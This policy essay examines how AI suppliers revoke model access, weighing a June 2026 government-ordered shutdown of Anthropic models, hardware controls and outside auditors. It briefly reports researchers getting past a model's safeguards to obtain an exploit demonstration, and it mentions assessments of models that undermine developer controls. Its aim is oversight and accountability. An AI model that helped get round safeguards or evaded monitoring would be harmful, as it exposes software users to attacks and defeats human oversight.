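Punishing an ally also harms the supplier. The ally may host its troops, share intelligence or have billions of dollars of orders outstanding, and may be able to buy from someone else. The harm is immediate, while the benefit, better behaviour by other buyers, is uncertain and comes later. While an investigation is unfinished, the supplier does not have to decide whether to punish the ally. In February 2025, 53 cases were still open on the Defense Department's list, and the State Department had received 23 of them more than three years earlier. Whether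 or not anyone intended the delay, it allowed sales to continue without a decision on whether the buyer had cheated.

AI companies may also be reluctant to revoke access from partners they rely on. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor, sells access to Anthropic's models and belongs to Project Glasswing. If Amazon's security team misused Mythos, Anthropic would have strong reasons to treat the incident as a misunderstanding, whereas it could close a small company's account with much less trouble.

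### The June 2026 shutdown

The best evidence on revocation in AI comes from June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models.

The first cut-off affected only one partner. In early June, Anthropic admitted SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, to Project Glasswing. Shortly afterwards, the White House asked Anthropic to remove the company over alleged ties to China, which SK Telecom denied. Anthropic complied immediately, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, which relies on reporting by Wired.

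On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Amazon's researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon told the White House about these findings.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to bar all foreign nationals from both models. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. Both were off by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank that criticised the order.

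The Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter, a notice to a particular company that it now needs an export licence. Lawfare explains that these letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Under the same rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. An engineer from India working in San Francisco therefore lost access along with users in Delhi.

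Some early partners kept access to a restricted model throughout, because the order covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but not Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given its first partners in April. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, names the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco among those that kept it.

Constantin also reports that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost access, but it may never have had any. On 1 July the European Commission said that Anthropic's invitation to ENISA had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The order seems to have delayed access that Anthropic had promised.

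Access was restored in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes the letter granting this permission, which also covers foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The list had more than 100 companies and institutions, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it was the version with stronger safeguards.

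The government lifted its export controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new classifier that blocked more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon had found. The classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests.

Fable 5 was available again to its users, but Anthropic said it was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to other partners in the United States and abroad. Fortune (2026) reported that both models were available again to their respective users. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, but Techzine reports that ENISA didn't get the newer version, 5.1.

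| User and model | After the order of 12 June | When access came |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public users of Fable 5 | Cut off | 1 July |
| US organisations on the approved list, Mythos 5 | Cut off, if they already had it | From 26 June |
| Other Glasswing partners, Mythos 5 | Cut off, if they already had it | Later, after further talks with the US government |
| Some early partners, Mythos Preview | Kept access | No interruption |
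| ENISA, Mythos 5 | Promised access held up | By September |

### How fast and how precise

The shutdown worked very well technically. In one evening, Anthropic withdrew a product used around the world. It also removed one partner, SK Telecom, without disrupting the others.

Anthropic could not remove the people covered by the order, because the order depended on nationality, which its account records didn't reliably show. R Street argues that compliance was impossible because a cloud service collects little more than an email address and users can easily disguise their location. This argument is fair for a public product with hundreds of millions of users, but it is less convincing for vetted partners, because a supplier could record the nationality of 25 or 75 named users when it admits an organisation. The supplier could then cut off two foreign contractors at the hospital-software company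 while the rest of the team went on fixing flaws.

Collecting the nationality of partners' staff would give the supplier sensitive information and make it easier for a government to demand that it exclude people because of where they come from. But the supplier also has to know beforehand who belongs to other groups it may want to remove, such as everyone employed by a staffing agency where a leak occurred.

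The shutdown lasted 18 days because Anthropic and the government had to negotiate, and Anthropic had to build and test a new classifier. Switching Fable 5 back on took about a day. During the shutdown, a partner using Mythos 5 to check whether a patch worked had to find another way, while attackers could keep using whatever models they had. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, partly because they thought models like Mythos were not uniquely good at hacking.

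This drawback gives a supplier a reason to keep suspensions narrow where it can. If one engineer's account looks suspicious, the supplier could suspend that account and let colleagues continue under closer monitoring. If the company itself appears to be a front, the supplier should cut off all of the company's access at once.

### How fair

Nobody publicly accused a Glasswing partner of misusing the model. Amazon's finding concerned the public version, and the allegation against SK Telecom was about its connections. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a partner it caught misusing the model, particularly an important one.

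Even the case against SK Telecom is hard to assess from outside. The company had only seven employees in China and earned about $1.9 million there in 2024. Its parent, SK Group, has much larger Chinese interests, but those would be just as good a reason to exclude another SK Group company, the chipmaker SK hynix, which received Mythos access in the same expansion. US officials may have had stronger evidence that they did not publish.

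The order of 12 June was also hard to contest. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It later tested other models with the technique from Amazon's report and found that all of them, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that one of the rules the department cited concerns military-intelligence uses by particular countries, such as Russia and China. The order nevertheless covered foreigners from every country.

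Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before Congress in July. S&P Global reported that he said the government had evaluated the risk itself, and that an "is informed" letter doesn't need other departments' approval. There is a good argument that officials shouldn't have to spend a month consulting first if they believe thousands of people can turn a public model into a hacking tool.

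But an emergency measure needs a prompt explanation and a way to challenge it afterwards. Here the partners depended on talks between Anthropic and the government, to which most of them presumably weren't invited. The first organisations got access back because they were on Lutnick's list. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, who complained of "No law. No process. No oversight." The partners who had kept Mythos Preview did so because of the order's wording, not because they had behaved better than anyone else.

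A fairer procedure for a partner suspected of misuse could still be fast. The supplier could suspend the account at once, give its reasons within a few days, and have someone who wasn't involved in the decision hear the partner's answer. It could withhold details that would reveal how it detects violations. A partner that loses access for reasons unrelated to its conduct should get notice when that is safe, and time to finish urgent repairs.

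### Who holds the model

Anthropic could act so quickly because it had never handed over a copy of the model. The supplier revokes hosted access by changing the account's permissions and canceling its keys. It also has to stop any automated agents still working for the partner, since an agent started on Friday might otherwise run all weekend.

When a partner uses a cloud company's version of the model, the cloud company also has to act to cut off access. On 30 June Anthropic said when Fable 5 would return to its own services, but promised only that it would return "as quickly as possible" to those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A short delay in restoring access is harmless, but a short delay in cutting it off would matter much more if somebody were using a stolen login to collect exploits.

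A partner may instead want to run the model on its own computers, for example because its network has no connection to the internet. If the supplier hands over an ordinary copy of the weights, it can revoke access only by asking the partner to delete them. The partner can sign a statement that it has done so, but nobody can rule out a second copy. Suing the partner might win the supplier compensation, but it wouldn't remove a copy the partner had kept.

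Some protection is possible between these extremes, when the model runs on machines that the supplier doesn't own but has some technical control over. Much of the relevant work comes from efforts to control AI chips, where exporters also want to know what happens on someone else's machines.

### Remote-user lists

An export licence for chips traditionally names the company that will receive them. But a data centre in Malaysia can rent its chips over the internet to a company in China, which gets the computing power without importing the chips. In January 2026 BIS therefore began asking companies seeking to export certain advanced chips to China to list remote users connected with countries of concern. Buyers also had to screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

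An AI supplier could ask for a similar list when its model runs on a partner's cloud. The list would name every person, company and automated tool with access to the machine. After a revocation, the supplier could check that the operator had removed all the names. The method is ready to use because it needs only paperwork and access records. However, the operator writes the list, so a partner that secretly resold access would leave its customers off.

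### Chip location checks

A location check works because no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key built into the hardware and sends it back. The server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it cannot make the chip seem closer.

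Such a check would have made the alleged smuggling in the Super Micro case harder to hide. The dummy servers had no working chips to sign the number. If the real chips were in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, their reply to a server in Singapore would have taken at least 38 milliseconds. An inspector who expected an answer within 10 milliseconds would have known, without entering the warehouse, that something was wrong.

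In December 2025 Nvidia said that it had built optional software that could help customers locate their chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress earlier that year, would make location checks compulsory for exported AI chips. The basic method is therefore workable, but it fails if someone extracts the chip's key. A chip also can't respond if it isn't connected to a network, so the exporter has to decide whether a missing response means a broken cable or a theft.

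For model weights, knowing a chip's location is much less useful. A chip could stay in the approved building while its operator copied the weights to another machine or let an unapproved user log in. Location checks would help mainly if the weights could run only on particular chips.

### Hardware-based guarantees

Confidential computing could tie the weights to a chip in this way. The supplier sends the partner an encrypted copy. Before the model can start, remote attestation confirms that the partner's processor is genuine and running the approved software. The supplier then releases a key that works only inside the processor's sealed area. The partner can use the model but, if the protection holds, can't read or copy the weights.

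The supplier can make the key expire. If it lasts 24 hours, the partner's software has to request a new one each day, and the supplier can revoke access by refusing. The partner might then keep access for up to 24 more hours. A one-hour key would shorten that, but a network failure of more than an hour would also cut off a partner that had done nothing wrong. An isolated network couldn't request keys, so someone would have to bring them in by hand.

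Nvidia already sells AI chips with confidential computing. But researchers have defeated some sealed processors by attaching equipment to the machine's memory. This requires physical access, which a dishonest partner would have if the machine were in its own building. The protection is more convincing in a data centre run by a third company, because that company's staff would have to help with the attack.

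Researchers have also proposed chips that would enforce limits themselves, for instance by working only with a current licence or running only approved kinds of task. These could make it possible to revoke access even when the partner owns the hardware.

| Measure | What it can tell or do for the supplier | Maturity | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote-user list | Names who should have access | In use for some chip exports | The operator writes the list |
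| Chip location check | Shows roughly where a chip is | Working software, but optional | Doesn't show who is using the chip |
| Encrypted weights with an expiring key | Stops the model when the key runs out | Suitable chips are on sale | Physical tampering |
| Chip that enforces a licence | Stops the chip itself | Mostly research and prototypes | Nobody has tested it widely against determined owners |

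For a model as dangerous as Mythos, none of this is yet a good substitute for the supplier keeping the weights. If a supplier has to let a partner run the model elsewhere, it should encrypt the weights, use short-lived keys, and choose a partner it would trust even if revocation failed.

### What stays with the partner

Revoking access doesn't recover what the model has already produced. R Street noted that the June order did not prevent an American from using the model and forwarding the results to a foreigner. A partner that loses access can likewise pass on whatever it saved.

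In the earlier example, the hospital-software company had fixed or reported 38 of the 40 flaws it found. If Anthropic cut off its access, the company would still know about the other two and might be able to exploit them with a weaker model. In an October 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users hadn't yet received them in an update. Someone with a detailed list of unfixed flaws might need even less help from a model.

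If Anthropic still has the log, it can warn the people who maintain the affected software about the two remaining flaws. The partner's knowledge of those flaws loses most of its value once users install the fixes. When a supplier revokes access, it should therefore search the partner's past work as far back as the logs go.

Biological designs are harder to deal with than ordinary software flaws. If a partner has used a model to design a harmful protein, no software update can make the design safe. The supplier may be able to warn DNA synthesis companies to look for the sequence, but this would help only if the partner needed to buy the DNA from one of them. Blocking the request beforehand therefore matters much more for biological designs.

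The partner's staff also keep what they learned. An engineer who has spent six months with Mythos may know how to divide a large program among many agents, which kinds of flaw to look for first, and how to weed out false reports. She can use the same methods with another model. Most of this knowledge is useful for defence, and a contract could not reasonably prevent her from keeping it. But a partner that loses access will usually still be better at finding flaws than it was before it joined.

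### How long a cut-off hurts

A partner that has been cut off may lose little, even at first, if a competing AI company gives it access. Otherwise, it can wait for an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, to match the capability it lost.

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI put that wait at six to seven months for cyber tasks. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of cyber ability, scored about as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a similar gap in July. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

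Scores like these average many tasks, so an open model with the same score as an older closed one may be worse at the particular job a partner needs. But they are good enough to show roughly how quickly a penalty shrinks. In the earlier example, losing Mythos cost the hospital-software company $600,000 a year compared with the best alternative. If Anthropic cut the company off two months after releasing a model, and an equally good open model came out four and a half months after the cut-off, the company would lose about $225,000. The less a partner would lose from being cut off, the more likely detection has to be to make cheating unprofitable.

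The company would lose more if Anthropic also denied it access to later models. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.2 in November, so by the time an open model matches Mythos 5, approved partners will be using a newer model. A permanent exclusion could leave the company about half a year behind for as long as open models lag Anthropic's. A hospital-software company may be able to tolerate that, but a security firm that sells flaw-finding could lose its customers to competitors with newer models.

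Uren (2026) goes further in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreeing with Western cybersecurity agencies that it is already too late to keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users. That is right for many older abilities, as Anthropic's tests of Amazon's technique suggest. The argument is less persuasive for the newest ones, because half a year gives software makers time to find and fix many of the flaws that attackers would otherwise discover first.

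Cutting off a partner's access can be worthwhile even if it won't hurt the partner for long. If Anthropic discovers that a front company is collecting exploits, closing the account denies the company several months of access to the strongest model. But the company can still use the exploits it has already collected, so being able to close an account in a minute helps a supplier much less if it takes two months to notice the misuse.

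## Who checks the company that grants the access?

For the most part, nobody outside the company checks it. The company sells access to its restricted model, decides which buyers to trust, reads their logs and chooses whether to tell anyone about a violation. Its job of policing partners conflicts with its interest in keeping them as customers.

Suppose a supplier discovers that the hospital-software company let an outsider use its account to break into a clinic. If the supplier reports this, it loses a customer and gets bad publicity, at a total cost of, say, $5 million. If it keeps quiet and the story comes out later, it loses $50 million. Keeping quiet is cheaper as long as the chance of exposure is below 10%. A dishonest partner makes much the same calculation. The supplier will report reliably only if it expects someone else to find out.

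Suppliers have reasons to be strict. A partner that attacked a hospital with a restricted model could ruin the program, and the supplier's staff presumably don't want anyone to get hurt. But the commercial reasons are strongest for violations that would become public anyway. The public learned about the Discord group's use of Mythos from a tip to Bloomberg, and outsiders can't tell whether there have been other incidents that stayed secret.

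### Inspectors who also promote sales

Governments face a similar problem. In March 2020 the United States moved control of most pistol and rifle exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, partly to reduce the burden on gun makers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) compares the three fiscal years before the year of the move with the three after it. The value of these exports rose by 7%, to $1.03 billion, mainly because of sales to resellers, particularly in countries where diversion or misuse was likely.

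BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that checks buyers, had no dedicated staff for these checks in the regions with the highest risk of diversion, so it could ask the International Trade Administration to make them. That agency, also part of the department, mainly promotes American exports. Its staff might introduce a gun maker to a foreign distributor and later have to inspect the same distributor, knowing that a bad report could stop the sales they had helped arrange. GAO found that neither agency had guidance on keeping export promotion separate from inspections. That is a serious gap even if no official was ever lenient with a distributor.

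An AI company can avoid the simplest form of this conflict by keeping the people who sold an account out of decisions about its flagged sessions. It could also require a second reviewer for its largest customers. These rules would help with a salesperson's bias, but the reviewers would still work for a company that profits from the sale, whereas BIS earns nothing when a gun maker finds a new distributor.

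The Commerce Department eventually tightened its rules. In October 2023 it paused some new licences for private buyers after learning that recipients had diverted or misused several legally exported guns, including one used in a political assassination in a neighbouring country. In 2024 it cut the normal life of a firearms licence from four years to one and adopted a policy of usually refusing private buyers in 36 high-risk countries. An AI company that found a similar pattern among its partners could change its terms faster, but it could also leave them unchanged and tell no one what it had found.

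### Auditors who can demand the records

GAO and the inspectors general could expose the failures in arms monitoring because they can demand an agency's records. For its 2025 review of possible arms violations, requested by a congressional committee, GAO read the Defense Department's list of incidents, interviewed staff at 10 diplomatic posts, and watched inventory checks in five countries.

The most important finding was often that a record didn't exist. The State Department, for example, couldn't document how it had handled most of the incidents. An auditor who depended on the department's goodwill would have struggled to tell whether a file was missing or officials didn't want to share it.

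No public auditor appears to have comparable power over trusted-access programs. Instead, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to invite in evaluators they chose themselves.

### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. The company provides equipment and office space. It can also require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

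METR's earlier terms were worse. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, but when a company holds a veto, readers of a published review can't know whether it has blocked others.

Redaction can still remove much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. It gives its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from helping its competitors move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's conclusions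 depended on that evidence, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the redacted evidence themselves.

METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold meant to give early warning.

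These three reports cover research speed and misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend), not what vetted partners do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the evaluators' role includes checking "adherence to safety practices and commitments", which is broad enough to cover partner checks. It is unclear whether METR can open a partner's file. Employee-like access might not be enough to read the logs, since only a few approved reviewers can.

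Amodei compared the arrangement to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at will. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

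Gyges is right about authority. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, but Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR if METR reported that Anthropic had ignored violations by a major partner. Doing so would be embarrassing, which gives METR some protection, but much less than GAO has. The social ties would probably matter less for end use than for broad judgements about risk, because a reviewer has little room for leniency about whether someone answered a warning within a week.

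Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators will test models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company also says pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator.

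Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so some of its clients may be Anthropic's vetted partners. It would probably understand a bank's security work better than METR would, but it would have more reason not to offend the bank.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In November OpenAI signed up four outside groups, which it names in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their first assessments cover alignment and safeguards "for models during training and internal use", according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That description does not include partners' use of the models after release.

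| Assessor | What it examines | Limits on publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and reward | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
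| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | As for METR, and nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the non-profit research lab Transluce, sets out unusually detailed terms. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, without payment. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

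An end-use audit should copy those last two terms. If a supplier refused to show an auditor the files on its ten largest partners, the public would at least learn of the refusal. A board committee could also read details of a violation that were unsafe to publish.

Apollo's rule on interviews would suit an end-use audit less well. Apollo can't publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee revealed that a manager had told her to ignore warnings about a big customer, OpenAI would have little reason to confirm it. Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it couldn't tell readers what the employee had said.

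Even within its assigned subject, Apollo thinks it has too little access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a team of six for four months. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December Apollo was complaining that the terms were too narrow for a credible assessment. Its head of research said OpenAI had treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but argues that it doesn't keep that promise.

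The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that it is too early to talk about auditing, because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies also rarely make structured safety claims that an auditor could prove wrong.

End use is easier to audit than misalignment. An auditor can find out whether a partner had the two certified testers it listed, whether a person read a serious flag, and how many days passed before anyone closed the account. Suppliers could open these files to auditors now, without waiting for better ways to measure misalignment.

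### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI. Anthropic explains that the companies pledged in the accord to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

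The companies have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due, so they could agree on an audit that leaves out something the standards later require. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI already counts its four assessors towards its commitments under the accord. If the government accepts such assessors, a company could meet its commitments with auditors who don't check any customers.

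It is also unclear what the auditors will be able to publish, or what would happen to a company that missed a deadline. The January standards could settle the question of partners. An AI company's internal controls could cover who may approve a partner and who must be told when one breaks the rules, just as an ordinary company's controls cover, for example, who may approve a payment.

### Early access for the government

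The federal government also checks some models itself. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Officials could use that time to test, for example, how well a model writes exploits.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. After seeing this, a company will probably not feel free to refuse a voluntary test.

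The case for early access is still good. Once millions of people can use a model, the government can do little about a dangerous ability except order a shutdown like the one in June. A month of testing before release would give the developer time to fix the problem, and government testers may know about threats that they can't describe to a company. Officials can also fairly point out that the June shutdown relied on export law, which existed long before the framework.

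The secrecy is harder to defend. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass. That reason doesn't apply to the number of models the government has tested, or to the rules it uses when it asks a company to hold one back.

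Early access also comes too early to reveal misuse by partners, since the government sees the model before most of them do. The government isn't a neutral judge of who should get access, either. It had SK Telecom removed from Glasswing, drew up the list of organisations that got Mythos 5 back in June, and takes part in reviews for Anthropic's most sensitive tier. An official who audited those choices would partly be auditing colleagues. GAO or an inspector general could audit them more independently if Congress gave them access to the companies' files.

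### A minimum public record

Outsiders could judge a program much better if the supplier published a short table every six months, modelled on the State Department's annual Blue Lantern figures. Here is an invented example for a new program with 800 partners.

| Item | What the supplier reports |
| --- | --- |
| Applications | 800 admitted, 200 refused |
| Partners checked | 60 chosen at random, 60 chosen because something looked suspicious |
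| Adverse findings | 3 in the random group, 15 in the suspicious group |
| Causes | 7 partners didn't answer, 5 worked outside their declared purpose, 4 shared access, 2 had poor security |
| Revocations | 6 partners |
| Time from first warning to decision | Median 6 days, longest 41 days |

The table separates random checks from checks of suspicious cases because combining them would be misleading. Of all 120 checks, 18 (15%) were adverse, but the random checks alone suggest that about 5% of partners have a problem, or about 40 of the 800. With only 60 random checks, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%, so the supplier should publish the number of checks as well as the percentage.

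The causes matter because they call for different responses. If most adverse partners didn't answer, the supplier may need better contact details or a firmer rule about replying. If most shared access, it should look at how partners hand out logins. The time to a decision would reveal delays like those auditors found at BIS and the State Department.

Readers would also need a reason to believe the table. An outside auditor could take the supplier's full list of flagged cases, pick 50 at random that staff had closed as harmless, and review them again. If staff had wrongly closed 5% of such cases, the auditor would have a 92% chance of picking at least one wrongly closed case. The supplier couldn't prepare by tidying up a few files, because it wouldn't know which 50 the auditor would choose.

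### Confidentiality, cost and attackers

Partners may object that the table would expose them, as some of Glasswing's first partners feared, but it doesn't need to name them. OpenAI has already published a rough count of its approved organisations. If a tier had only four partners, competitors could probably work out which one had lost access, so the supplier could combine that tier with another. The Commerce Department's auditors similarly left out descriptions of the goods.

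The cost would be modest for a large company. A program with five times Blue Lantern's budget would cost about $10 million a year, or 5% of what Anthropic alone expects to invest in its work with Accenture in an average year. A small supplier with 20 partners could publish once a year and share an auditor with other small suppliers.

The table could also help attackers. A buyer planning to steal exploits would learn that he typically has six days between the first warning and a decision. If the listed causes never included sharing access, resellers could infer that they were unlikely to be caught. The supplier could give the sensitive figures to an auditor immediately and publish them after fixing the weakness. The overall number of checks and revocations is safer to publish and may discourage cheating.

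Honest reporting could also make a careful company look bad. A supplier that makes 120 checks and finds 18 problems would get worse headlines than a competitor that makes no checks and so has no problems to report. Each company therefore has a reason to let others publish first. The minimum standards due in January could remove that reason by requiring all six companies to publish the same table on the same day.
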